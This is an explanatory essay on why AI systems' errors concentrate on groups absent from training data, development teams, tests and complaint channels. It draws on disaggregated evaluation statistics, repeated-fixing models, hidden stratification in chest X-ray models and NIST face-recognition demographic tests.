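# Why AI deployment failures concentrate on populations unseen by developers and evaluators

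## What it means for a population to be unseen

AI systems that match faces, transcribe speech, read medical scans or answer questions make more mistakes for some groups of people than for others. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) collect examples in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*. Six object-recognition programs did substantially worse on photographs of household goods from poorer countries and homes. Five commercial speech-recognition systems, from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft, had much higher error rates for Black speakers than for white ones. All five companies had enough money for testing, but researchers at Stanford published the gap.

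A deployment failure is an error that a system makes in real use rather than in a test. Some deployment failures may last because the people who suffer them are missing from the places where a developer would notice. A group is an unseen population if it is missing, or nearly missing, from the data, the development team, the tests or the feedback channels, which are the routes by which news of a failure reaches someone able to correct it. A group can be missing from only one of these, so it matters which one it is missing from.

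### From data collection to complaints

A hypothetical company builds a face-matching program for shops. A camera photographs each customer, and the program compares the picture with photographs of people the shop has banned.

The work starts when somebody chooses whose faces to collect and what to record about them. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) points out that engineers often skip this step and use an existing dataset. The engineers train the program on one part of the data and hold back another part for testing. Each test case needs a reference answer, which the test counts as correct, such as the label "same person" for a pair of portraits.

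Populations can also go unseen during design. *Appendix A* of the AI risk guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) assigns the job of setting out a system's purpose and assumptions to a group that includes data scientists, product managers, funders and members of the communities the system will affect. The company decides whether any community members take part.

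The next stage is testing, where the program can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a wrong match, as when the program matches an innocent shopper to a banned thief. A false negative is a missed match, as when the thief walks in and no alert sounds. Vendors like to quote results on a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases for comparing systems, such as ten thousand pairs of portraits that every vendor's program must sort. An average over a benchmark can hide one group's errors. Barocas and colleagues imagine a test with 90 cases from group A and 10 from group B, and a system that gets every A right and every B wrong. Its accuracy is 90 per cent. A disaggregated evaluation, which reports the error rate separately for each group, would show an error rate of zero for A and 100 per cent for B.

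Much testing is less formal than this. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 practitioners who put language models into products, most of them using models that other companies had trained. Twelve began with "vibe checks", unstructured trials in which the developer judges the output by feel, and one said the most important evaluation was "just individual designer vibing". None ran the big benchmark suites on their products. Van der Maden and colleagues defend vibe checks as a sensible response to unpredictable software, and they may be right. But a designer's feel is presumably most reliable for the designer's own language and circumstances, so a company that relies on it will soon fail to test for groups missing from its team.

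Most matching programs output a score and report a match when it exceeds a threshold that somebody has to choose. A higher threshold means fewer false positives and more false negatives. It is not always clear who sets it. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a test in which the American Civil Liberties Union compared members of the US Congress with a database of mugshots, using Amazon's Rekognition program at its default setting. The program falsely matched 28 of them. Amazon replied that police ought to use a threshold of 95 or 99 per cent. The paper counters that Amazon had promoted the service at 80 or 85, that the advice to go higher was in manuals customers did not read, and that at least one police client did not know it needed to change anything.

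By this point the program has left the company. A shop's purchasing manager has bought it and a security guard operates it. European Union law divides responsibility between the provider who develops a system and the deployer who uses it. However, the EU has postponed the duties for many high-risk systems by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick. The people at the shop door may also differ from the people in the dataset. Suresh and Guttag call the first group the use population and the second the development population.

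Complaints are the last step, and the one where it is least clear who is responsible. The guard who uses the program can call the vendor, but the shopper it is used on may never learn that a program was involved.

### Four kinds of absence

Each kind of absence can occur alone, as some invented cases show.

A population can be absent from the training data even when the developers and testers belong to it. Suppose a Glasgow company with Scottish engineers trains a dictation program on recordings from an American library, tests it on Scottish volunteers, and sells it to Scottish offices that complain freely. The program does badly with Scottish speech, but the first test reveals the problem because the volunteers are Scottish.

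A population can be unseen because it is absent from the team. Suppose a translation company has plenty of Tamil training text, a good Tamil benchmark and Tamil customers who write in every week, but no Tamil speaker on its staff. When a customer complains that the translations sound rude, nobody at the company can tell whether she is right or whether a proposed fix has helped.

A population can be unseen because it is absent from the tests. Suppose the makers of an app for identifying skin rashes have thousands of photographs of children in their training data, a children's dermatologist on the team and regular letters from parents, but their benchmark contains only adults. They release whichever version scores best on adults, and eventually they release one that is worse for children than the version it replaced.

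A population can be unseen because it is absent from the feedback channels. For example, a welfare office might use a program to flag fraudulent claims. Recent immigrants are well represented in the training records and the tests, and two of the programmers are immigrants. But the letter that stops a payment lists only an English-language phone line. When a rule change causes the program to wrongly flag many immigrants' claims, nobody who could correct the program hears about it.

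A population is often unseen in some ways but not others. *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (2018), which draws on interviews and a survey of industry practitioners, includes an account from a developer of image-captioning software that recognised celebrities from some countries but kept misidentifying major ones from others. The repair stalled because he knew Beyoncé's face, but if the data had too few pictures of a Taiwanese star, he had no idea what the missing pictures should look like. The data contained few pictures of the misidentified celebrities and the team included no one from their audience, but the feedback channel worked, since many customers had complained.

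A group can be nearly missing from a dataset even when the sampling is careful. A group that makes up 5 per cent of a population will make up about 5 per cent of a representative sample, and Suresh and Guttag still expect a model to be less reliable for it. Their framework sorts the sources of harm into six types, including unrepresentative data and unrepresentative benchmarks, but has no separate type for the make-up of the team or for how complaints are handled. The literature on teams mostly urges diversity. NIST's *Audience* (2023), another part of the risk guidelines, says that diverse teams create opportunities to surface problems, and Mihalcea, Andalibi and colleagues (2025), in *Which Humans?*, call for a computing profession that better resembles the people its products affect. Both state this as a principle and do not measure the effect. Even a diverse team will not have a member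 from every country where a global product is sold.

### The argument in premises

The explanation from absence comes to this:

1. Error rates differ between groups.
2. They tend to be higher for groups absent from development, that is, from the data or the team.
3. Tests before release tend to miss the difference.
4. Use after release tends not to report it.

Therefore the remaining failures, the faults still present after developers have fixed the ones they found, concentrate on those groups.

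The argument depends largely on premises 3 and 4. Suppose a program starts with as many faults affecting group A as group B. If its developers find most of the faults that affect A and few of those that affect B, then after some rounds of repair most of the remaining faults will affect B. Premises 1 and 2 make this concentration worse but aren't needed to produce it. The argument also assumes that developers fix the faults they find.

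A disaggregated evaluation that included enough people in every group and found no gap would count against premise 1. Such an evaluation is hard to produce because a gap may appear only under conditions the test leaves out. Glasses, for example, might confuse a face-matching program more when women wear them than when men do, and a test on faces without glasses would never show it. Barocas and colleagues therefore want evaluators to cover a range of values for each such factor before they conclude that there is no gap. They regard most of the well-known evaluations as exploratory, so a gap found in one is only a reason to look further and doesn't establish the premise either.

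Premise 2 would be weaker if groups with ample data and many members on the development team had error rates just as high, or if adding data didn't narrow the gaps. Suresh and Guttag illustrate the second possibility with a story about two engineers. One has a smile detector that misses women's smiles, and it improves when she adds more pictures of women. The other has a program that rates job candidates and marks women down. It learned from human assessors' ratings, which are a proxy (a measurable stand-in) for real ability, and it picked up the assessors' preferences. Adding more records of women changes nothing because those records carry the same biased ratings.

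Evidence against premise 3 would be records showing that developers' ordinary tests had exposed gaps between groups before release about as often as they exposed faults that affect everybody. There is some reason to doubt that such records are common. Darker-skinned women made up 7.4 per cent of the images in one widely used face benchmark and 4.4 per cent in another. *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harms from AI, still lists unrepresentative benchmarks as a cause of disparities that go unnoticed or uncorrected.

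Premise 4 would be false if complaints arrived from each group in proportion to the errors it suffered. *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* surveyed 267 practitioners, and 51 per cent of respondents rated it at least "very" accurate that their teams often found serious problems only after deployment, despite earlier user studies. Interviewees described learning about such problems from customer complaints or the press. This supports premise 3 but counts against a strong version of premise 4, because the complaints did reach the teams. The survey cannot provide a count of the problems that nobody reported, but among respondents whose teams had found no fairness problems, 80 per cent suspected that there might be some.

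### Rival explanations

Absence is not the only thing that could produce a lasting gap.

Some tasks may simply be harder for some groups. Suppose a program predicts a disease from a blood test. In group A, half the members have a 1 per cent risk and half a 99 per cent risk. In group B, the test is less informative, and half have a 40 per cent risk and half a 60 per cent risk. A program that knows these risks exactly and always guesses the likelier outcome will be wrong for 1 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B. More data of the same kind won't help. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) proves the general point. It examines six ways groups can differ, and the best possible predictor doesn't guarantee equal performance in any of them. A performance gap alone is therefore weak evidence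 of a fault. But the best possible predictor is only the best for the inputs someone chose. If another blood test would have been decisive for group B and no one thought to include it, the difficulty itself results from group B being unseen.

Poor recording conditions are another possible explanation for the gap. In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission brought a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters. The commission alleged that Rite Aid regularly used blurry pictures from badly lit places, although a vendor had warned that the system depended on good ones. Raji and colleagues cite a report that the Las Vegas police used unsuitable images in almost half of one year's face searches. If conditions fully explain the gap, it should close once everyone is recorded with the same camera in the same light. But the effects of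 conditions are hard to separate from those of group membership, because bad light degrades face detection more for people with darker skin.

When a comparison is confounded, a gap in performance between groups may come from another factor that differs between them. NIST's 2019 evaluation of face-recognition systems found more false negatives for images of Asian people than for images of Black or white people. But Barocas and colleagues relay NIST's caution that the time between the two photographs in each pair also differed between the groups, and faces change with time. Pfohl and colleagues correct for such differences by reweighting the whole population to match the group in question on a chosen factor. They warn that the correction can hide a real fault. In some settings, a program that fits a group badly because the data included too few of its members will pass the corrected test just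 as a perfect program would.

The last rival explanation is neglect, in which somebody knew of the error and left it alone. Raji and colleagues mention a face-recognition pilot by New York's transit authority that went ahead despite a reported error rate of 100 per cent. According to the FTC's complaint, Rite Aid failed to test its system's accuracy before or after deployment, and did not ask for a second vendor's test results even though it knew about false positives by the time it hired that vendor. When it announced the case, the FTC said false positives were more likely in stores in areas where Black or Asian residents were the largest group than in areas where white residents were. Commissioner Bedoya wrote in a separate statement that it had "been clear for years" that face recognition can work less well for women and for people with darker skin.

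Neglect would violate the assumption that developers and operators fix the problems they find, and better testing would not correct it. Dated records can sometimes show that a failure came from neglect, if they include a warning that arrived before the harm did. Rite Aid's case is still hard to classify because, according to the FTC, the company knew that its system produced false positives but had never run a test that could have shown who was getting them.

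## How testing finds some groups' errors and misses others'

Even a company that tests diligently can miss one group's errors, and much of the reason is arithmetic.

### Averages

The overall error rate in a test is the sum of each group's share of the cases times that group's error rate:

overall error = (A's share × A's error rate) + (B's share × B's error rate) + …

In an illustrative face-matching test, Group A supplies 98 per cent of the cases, and the program gets 2 per cent of them wrong. Group B supplies the other 2 per cent, and the program gets 20 per cent of those wrong. The overall error rate is 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 20 = 2.36 per cent.

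If the engineers lowered B's error rate to match A's, the average would fall by 0.36 percentage points, to 2 per cent. Cutting A's error rate from 2 to 1.6 per cent would lower the average slightly more, even if B's rate stayed the same. An improvement of 0.36 points is also hard to detect. If testers ran two new samples of 1,000 cases through the same unchanged program, the two averages would differ by more than that over half the time.

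The overall error rate can fall while B's rises. Suppose a new version gets 1.5 per cent of A's cases wrong and 40 per cent of B's. Its overall error rate is 2.27 per cent, so a team that picks the version with the lowest overall rate will release it.

A disaggregated evaluation would show all this at once, but many developers don't publish one. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that standard industry leaderboards for language models rarely break results down by group. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. The review found that fewer than 4 per cent of the devices came with any information on race or ethnicity, and fewer than 19 per cent with results by age group.

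### Small samples

Breaking the results down by group creates a new problem, because the small group's error rate must be estimated from only a few cases. In a test of 1,000 cases with the same illustrative numbers, B has 20 cases and about 4 errors. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true error rates reasonably compatible with that result, runs from roughly 6 to 44 per cent. For A, with about 20 errors in 980 cases, it runs from roughly 1 to 3 per cent.

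So this test would probably show that B does worse than A, but not whether B's error rate is three times A's or twenty times. About one time in five, though, B's 20 cases would contain two errors or fewer, and the interval would then include A's rate of 2 per cent.

Many evaluators calculate a 95 per cent interval as p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured rate and n is the number of cases. This formula makes estimates from small samples look more precise than they are. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that when a model makes no errors the interval has zero width, which would mean that 20 correct answers out of 20 prove the model is never wrong. In their simulations with 100 cases, the formula's intervals contained the true value only 92.5 per cent of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which gives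 about 8 to 42 per cent for B's 4 errors in 20. The range of 6 to 44 per cent comes from an exact method that they consider too cautious, but the choice of formula matters much less than the shortage of cases.

When a test finds no errors, the rule of three gives an approximate upper limit for the true error rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5 per cent and solving for p gives a limit of approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths, and gave it for samples of more than 30. For 300 cases without errors, the limit is about 1 per cent. Smaller samples require solving the equation exactly, which gives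 a limit of 14 per cent for 20 cases without errors and 78 per cent for two.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same mathematics to safety tests of language models and argues that a test with no failures is good evidence that failures are not common. If B's true error rate were 20 per cent, a test of 20 cases would show no errors only about 1 per cent of the time. If it were 10 per cent, this would happen 12 per cent of the time, and the team might well believe that it had nothing to fix. These calculations assume that the cases are independent. Twenty photographs of the same two people provide much less evidence than twenty photographs of twenty people.

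The number of test cases falls very quickly when categories are combined. Suppose half of group B are women and a fifth of those women are over 70. The 1,000-case test then contains two women over 70 from group B. If the program gets 20 per cent of such women wrong, the test will show no errors for them 64 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8). With two cases, the measured error rate can only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent, none of which is near the true rate.

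Two sexes, six ethnic groups and five age bands make 60 combinations. If a test set of about 1,000 cases were spread evenly, each combination would have about 17, but the spread won't be even. Adding a fourth attribute with four values reduces the average to about four. According to *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024), evaluators tend to drop groups that are too small or merge them into a category such as "other". Merging can hide a small group's errors, because the largest group within "other" will dominate its error rate. The paper proposes estimating small groups' error rates from patterns in the whole dataset, and reports reliable results for groups with fewer than 25 cases. This seems clearly better than dropping them, although the estimates could mislead if a small group fails in a way that no larger group does.

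Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If an evaluator checks 60 groups and counts a gap as real if luck would produce it less than 5 per cent of the time, about three groups will look different by luck alone. The usual remedy is a stricter standard, but that makes a real gap in a small group even harder to establish. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) shows that a group with only a few cases may never yield conclusive evidence, however large the disparity looks. For example, if a system gets 30 per cent of all cases wrong, it will get two out of two wrong by luck 9 per cent of the time, so a group of two can't meet even the 5 per cent standard.

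*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) therefore recommends that evaluators report such a group as unresolved and look for other kinds of evidence, such as how the system reaches its decisions. This is right, and it matters for the explanation from absence. Readers who see "no significant difference" listed for a group of two may conclude that the system works for that group, even though the test had almost no chance of detecting a difference.

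### Repeated fixing

Developers usually test, fix the errors they find and test again, so differences in how well testing finds each group's errors build up over successive rounds.

A fault is a defect that causes a system to make errors in some cases. Suppose a program has 100 faults that affect only group A and 100 that affect only group B. The detection rate, the chance that one round of testing or feedback finds a given fault, is 60 per cent for A's faults and 10 per cent for B's. The developers fix every fault they find.

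| Rounds completed | A's remaining faults | B's remaining faults | B's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 | 40 | 90 | 69% |
| 2 | 16 | 81 | 84% |
| 3 | 6 | 73 | 92% |
| 4 | 3 | 66 | 96% |

The groups began equal, and after four rounds nearly all the remaining faults affect B. In general, a group that starts with N faults and has a detection rate of d will have, on average,

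N × (1 − d)^r

faults left after r rounds. The ratio of B's remaining faults to A's is therefore

(N_B / N_A) × ((1 − d_B) / (1 − d_A))^r.

In the example, the second bracket is 0.9/0.4, so the ratio grows 2.25-fold each round. Even if A had started with 1,000 faults and B with 100, B would have more left after three rounds.

Faults become more concentrated in B even though B has a third fewer than at the start. The difference between the two groups' fault counts peaks after the third round and then slowly shrinks, while B's share of the total keeps growing. After round four, two people could therefore disagree about whether the gap was closing, depending on which measure they used.

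Detection rates can differ this much without anyone being negligent. *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, a paper on software reliability by Brady, Anderson and Ball first presented in 1996, starts from the standard result that a fault survives t random tests with probability e^(−Et), where E is the proportion of tests that the fault affects. A fault that affects only group B can show up only in B's cases. Suppose that each fault affects the same proportion of its own group's cases, and that nine in ten test cases come from group A. Then a round of testing long enough to find 60 per cent of A's faults will find about 10 per cent of B's. If 98 per cent of the cases come from A, such a round will find about 2 per cent of B's, and after four rounds B will still have about 93 of its 100 faults.

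Brady and colleagues also note that when a debugging team concentrates its testing on one part of a program, that part improves quickly until returns diminish, while faults elsewhere remain. Somebody else who takes over the "tested" program often finds important faults quite quickly. Brady and colleagues argue that the first team's measurements give almost no information about how the program will perform for a customer who uses it differently.

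This suggests that developers could find more faults by shifting their attention. Suppose that after two rounds they switch to a test made up mostly of B's cases, and the two detection rates swap. After four rounds each group has 13 faults left, or 26 in total instead of 68. But if A has 98 per cent of the users and each group's remaining faults are weighted by its share of users, the average is 13 faults per user for the team that switched and about 4 for the team that didn't. A manager who judges the teams by this average will prefer the one that gave B less attention.

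### When the faults would not concentrate

The model assumes a lot. *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) lists the assumptions of a closely related theory: removing one fault doesn't change the failure rates of the others, the mix of inputs stays the same, and detection and correction are perfect. Each is doubtful for machine learning, though some matter more than others.

Faults are often not independent. If a dataset contains no pictures of people in headscarves, that one omission might cause dozens of faults, and whoever discovers it may fix them all together. If all 100 of B's faults had one cause with a 10 per cent chance of discovery in each round, there would be a 66 per cent chance that all 100 remained after four rounds and a 34 per cent chance that none did. The expected number remaining is still 66, but the number any particular group is left with depends much more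 on luck.

The assumption that rounds are independent matters more. A benchmark is a fixed set of cases, so it will miss the same faults in the fourth round as in the first. If the developers ran nothing else, A would still have 40 faults and B 90 after four rounds, and B's share would stay at 69 per cent. Faults also differ in how easy they are to find. Suppose half of A's faults have a detection rate of 90 per cent and half 30 per cent, while half of B's have 18 per cent and half 2 per cent. The averages are the same as before, but the hard faults tend to remain in both groups. After four rounds A has 12 faults left and B has 69, so B's share is 85 per cent instead of 96.

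Each new version and each change in who uses the system also introduces new faults. If each round begins with ten new faults for each group, the number left after testing settles at about 7 for A and 90 for B. B's share then levels off at 93 per cent, and further rounds of the same testing will not reduce it.

The most important assumption is that fixing A's faults does nothing for B. A neural network uses much the same machinery for everybody, so improving how it handles dim light, for example, may help both groups. If all 100 faults affected both groups, the developers could find each one through either group's cases, and fewer than two would remain for either group after four rounds, so faults would not be concentrated in B. If half of each group's faults were shared, about 2 would remain for A and 34 for B. Sharing half the faults therefore halves the harm to B, but B still has almost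 all the faults that remain. A repair for A can also introduce a fault for B.

In the model, developers fix every fault they find, for either group. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an interview study of machine-learning engineers, gives a reason to doubt this. One engineer tracked errors for different slices of the data, but went into the queue of bugs only after seeing "systematic mistakes for a large number of customers". This is a sensible way to ration time, but it puts small groups last. If developers fixed only half of the faults they found for B, about 81 would remain after four rounds instead of 66. Another engineer in the study looked for slices where their model did badly and collected more data for them, which would have the opposite effect.

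So faults would not concentrate on group B if the two groups' detection rates were equal, if B's rate were higher, or if nearly all repairs helped both groups. With enough rounds of testing and no new faults, all the faults would eventually disappear. At these rates, the expected number of faults falls below one after six rounds for group A and after 44 for group B.

In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) used an audit that tracked nine commercial services between 2020 and 2022. Three companies' services were tracked for each of three tasks, which were classifying the sentiment of text, the emotion in faces, and spoken commands. When one service improved, on average only 10 per cent of its newly correct answers were on cases that both rivals got wrong, although such cases made up 27 per cent of the errors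 it could have corrected. On those averages, an error that both rivals also made was about 30 per cent as likely to be corrected as other errors. In one comparison, Amazon's sentiment service corrected 303 errors, none of them on cases that both rivals had got wrong.

Unequal detection rates would produce this pattern, and people whose cases every service fails can't solve the problem by switching to a competitor. But the pattern may only mean that some cases are inherently hard. Toups and colleagues reply that they had no trouble labelling the failed examples themselves. That is some evidence against this explanation, although a case can be easy for people and hard for every current program. Their study also follows individual cases, so it doesn't show that the ones every service fails belong to any particular population.

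In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) tested 98 image-recognition models, from weak to strong, on two collections of household photographs from around the world and compared their accuracy by region. On DollarStreet, as models got better at the field's standard benchmark, accuracy rose almost twice as fast for European homes as for African ones. The gap between the two regions more than tripled between the weakest models and the strongest. On GeoDE, accuracy rose at similar rates in every region, and the gap was not reliably larger or smaller for better models.

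One dataset therefore fits the model's prediction and the other doesn't, which seems plausible if the effect depends on how much the repairs spill over. Richards and colleagues also retrained the last layer of an image model on more representative pictures, which cut the gap by more than two-thirds on both datasets. This supports the idea that absence from the data causes the gap more directly than the widening does, because they changed the data and measured the effect on the gap.

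### Groups nobody has labelled

All of this supposes that somebody knows which cases belong to group B. Often nobody has recorded it, or even thought of the group.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) named this problem. In hidden stratification, a dataset contains unrecognised subsets of cases that may affect how a model performs. A label such as "lung cancer" covers tumours that look quite different from one another, so a model can do well on the label overall while doing badly on one kind of tumour.

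Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' main example was collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, where air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. The researchers used a model that reproduced a well-known published system, trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set as having a drain or not.

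AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random image with the disease than to a random image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The model's AUC for detecting collapsed lungs was 0.87 overall, but it was 0.94 for patients with chest drains, which are a treatment for the condition, and 0.77 for patients without. The overall figure looked good because 80 per cent of the collapsed lungs in the test had drains, which the model had apparently learned to detect. Patients with drains have already been diagnosed, while an untreated collapsed lung can kill, so the model performed worse on the patients who most needed it.

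These untreated patients were in the data and the tests, but they went unseen because the tests had no label for them. Breaking the results down by age, sex or ethnicity would not have picked them out. The same paper found a smaller effect in a hip-fracture model, which detected 98 per cent of fractures overall but 90 per cent of subtle ones. The 90 per cent figure rests on only about four misses among 38 subtle fractures.

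Models have changed a great deal since 2019, but the reliance on drains has persisted through at least some of those changes. In *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025) tested eight foundation models, which are large pretrained models that engineers adapt to particular tasks. They looked separately at the smallest collapsed lungs, where the disease is hardest to see. When the image showed a chest drain, the best model found 97 per cent of these cases. When it didn't, none of the eight did better than guessing if the researchers trained only a simple classifier on top of the frozen model. Further training of the whole model raised detection of the cases without a drain to 72 per cent for one model and 59 per cent for another.

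*Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result for a model called MedCLIP, tested on the same public X-rays that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had used. The AUC was 0.84 with drains and 0.81 without, a gap of 0.03, compared with 0.17 for the 2019 model. However, an automatic labeller had decided which of the healthy lungs had drains, and when Pedersen and colleagues looked at five of the images, they found visible drains in three that it had marked as having none. Five images are far too few to estimate how often this happened, but the true gap could be somewhat larger or smaller. They also cite a test in which six models of the same general type, including MedCLIP, all did better with drains than without.

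Researchers have also searched for hidden groups without relying on a radiologist to find them by chance. Bissoto and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect enlarged hearts on a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays with unusually full records. An algorithm then sorted the test images into 15 groups by visual similarity and the model's scores. Accuracy ranged from 80 to 94 per cent across groups defined from the records, such as age, race and the angle of the X-ray, but from 61 to 92 per cent across the 15 discovered groups. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, an earlier study by the same team (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), reported a group of 738 skin lesions on which a cancer classifier was right 5 per cent of the time. Nearly all of them were harmless lesions that it had flagged as malignant.

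These comparisons are slightly unfair to the ordinary method, because an algorithm that sorts images partly by the model's scores will tend to group the model's false alarms together. The X-ray group with 61 per cent accuracy consisted almost entirely of images that the model had marked as showing an enlarged heart, so it is closer to a list of alarms than to a kind of patient. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) warns generally that anyone who finds a failing group by searching through errors should confirm it on separate data. Bissoto and colleagues formed their groups on one set of images and measured the gaps on another, which removes some of this concern.

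They also discovered a more telling group, made up disproportionately of heavy men. The model found only 10 per cent (±10 points) of the enlarged hearts in that group, compared with 47 per cent in the whole test. Testing by sex alone would have shown almost no difference, because the model found 48 per cent of men's enlarged hearts and 46 per cent of women's.

But demographic categories mostly explained little about the discovered groups, while the angle of the X-ray and the presence of medical devices explained more. This partly supports the rival explanation that gaps come from recording conditions, at least for this task. It also means the people with the most remaining failures may share no category that appears on a form. Two of the groups had similar records, both with many medical devices, yet the model found 39 per cent of enlarged hearts in one and 15 per cent in the other. Bissoto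 and colleagues could not determine how the two groups differed.

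## Face recognition and the question of who builds the system

Premise 2 of the explanation from absence is that errors are more common for groups missing from the data or the development team. Face recognition is a good test of this premise because companies in many countries have built programs for the same task, and the US government has tested them on the same photographs. If absence matters, programs from different countries should make more errors on the faces of different groups.

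People recognise faces of their own race more accurately than faces of other races. Phillips, Jiang and colleagues (2011), in *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms*, looked for the same effect in software. They took 13 programs from a 2006 NIST competition, eight from France, Germany and the United States and five from China, Japan and Korea. They put the programs' similarity scores on a common scale and added them up by region to make one combined Western program and one combined East Asian program. Each compared about 3.4 million photograph pairs of white people and 205,000 of East Asian people. One photograph in each pair was taken under studio lighting and the other in a place such as a corridor.

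At thresholds strict enough for most security uses, the Western program was more accurate on white faces and the East Asian program was more accurate on East Asian faces. A second test used only 40 pairs from each group, controlled for age and sex, and measured performance across all thresholds. In that test, both programs did better on white faces, but the gap was far larger for the Western program, so the program's origin still mattered.

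The study used millions of face pairs, but for a question about developers the sample is only 13 programs, which the study merged into two. Phillips and colleagues also had no access to the training data. They think all the teams probably used faces from an earlier competition, 70 per cent of them white and 22 per cent East Asian, and that the East Asian teams may have added more East Asian faces. This is a guess, though it would explain the results reasonably well.

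### Programs from London and Shanghai

For *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) ran a much larger test at NIST, using 189 programs from 99 developers and 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from police mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. False negative rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three, while false positive rates often differed by factors of 10 to more than 100. In the good-quality application photographs, false positives were most common for people born in East Africa, West Africa and East Asia, and least common for people born in Eastern Europe. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men.

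Some programs from China reversed the pattern for East Asian faces. The table shows false matches per million comparisons for a program from Imperial College London and one from Yitu, a company in Shanghai. Each comparison was between two different men, aged about 35 to 50 and born in the same country. Grother and colleagues had set both programs' thresholds to produce 30 false matches per million on a separate set of mugshots.

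| Country of birth | Imperial College London | Yitu |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | 34 | 32 |
| China | 1,020 | 30 |
| Japan | 890 | 140 |
| Philippines | 1,290 | 300 |
| Nigeria | 470 | 110 |
| Somalia | 6,760 | 2,510 |

The two programs performed almost identically on Polish men, but Imperial's made about 34 times as many false matches between Chinese men as Yitu's. Yitu's program did much worse on other East Asians, wrongly matching Filipino men ten times as often as Chinese men. This fits the company's statement at a 2017 meeting that its training data included about a billion photographs of Chinese nationals. Grother and colleagues did not know whether those photographs were all of its training data.

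### Why one threshold produces different error rates

Such large gaps arose because each program used the same threshold for everybody. In its current tests, covered on the *FRTE Demographics* page, NIST again sets each program's threshold to give 30 false matches per million overall. It then measures the false match rate at that threshold for each age group, sex and region of birth.

Suppose the similarity scores for pairs of different people form a bell curve in each of two groups. Group B's curve has the same shape as group A's but sits one standard deviation higher, because the program has learned less about what distinguishes B's faces. Nine in ten comparisons are between members of A, and the rest are between members of B. If the threshold is set to meet an overall target of 30 false matches per million comparisons, A has about 4 per million and B about 264. The program meets its target,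 but 88 per cent of its false matches come from the tenth of comparisons that involve B.

A modest shift has this effect because a strict threshold leaves only the extreme tail of each curve. At a lenient threshold that falsely matched 2 per cent of A's pairs, B's rate would be 7 times A's instead of 66 times. This may partly explain why Phillips and colleagues saw the clearest effect at strict thresholds.

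Even rates this low matter when a program searches a large database. If it compares one person's photograph with 10,000 photographs of other people from the same group, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 4 per cent for a member of A and 93 per cent for a member of B. An operator would presumably choose a stricter threshold for such searches, but the gap would remain. A company could also raise the threshold until B's rate was acceptable, but this would produce more false negatives for everyone. It usually can't set a separate threshold for B because, as NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* points out, a system generally has no way to reconfigure itself according to who is in the photograph.

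The same slides, updated in December 2025, describe a real search program that produced false matches for East Asian women about 200 times as often as for Eastern European women. Some of this gap was due to the database, which held 94,115 East Asian women and only 27,994 Eastern European women, so an East Asian woman had more chances of a false match. If nearly all false matches occur within a group, the imbalance explains a factor of 3.4 and leaves a factor of roughly 60 unexplained. In another NIST example, the rate for West African women was 19 times that for Eastern European women. The database held only 10,675 West African women, so the same correction raises that figure to about 50. With another program, the rate was no more than three times that for Eastern European women.

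NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* (2022) notes that a group will also have more false positives if the operator searches for its members more often, separately from the program's tendency to confuse them.

### What the comparison between countries rules out

The NIST test comes close to a natural experiment, in which circumstances vary a suspected cause while much else stays the same. The same testers ran every program on the same photographs and set thresholds by the same method, but the programs came from different countries.

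Some of the Chinese programs did not confuse East Asian faces more than European faces, though every program should if East Asian faces were simply more alike. Grother and colleagues conclude that high false positive rates for East Asians are not inevitable. The London and Shanghai programs received the same pictures, so lighting and cameras can't explain the difference between the two groups of programs.

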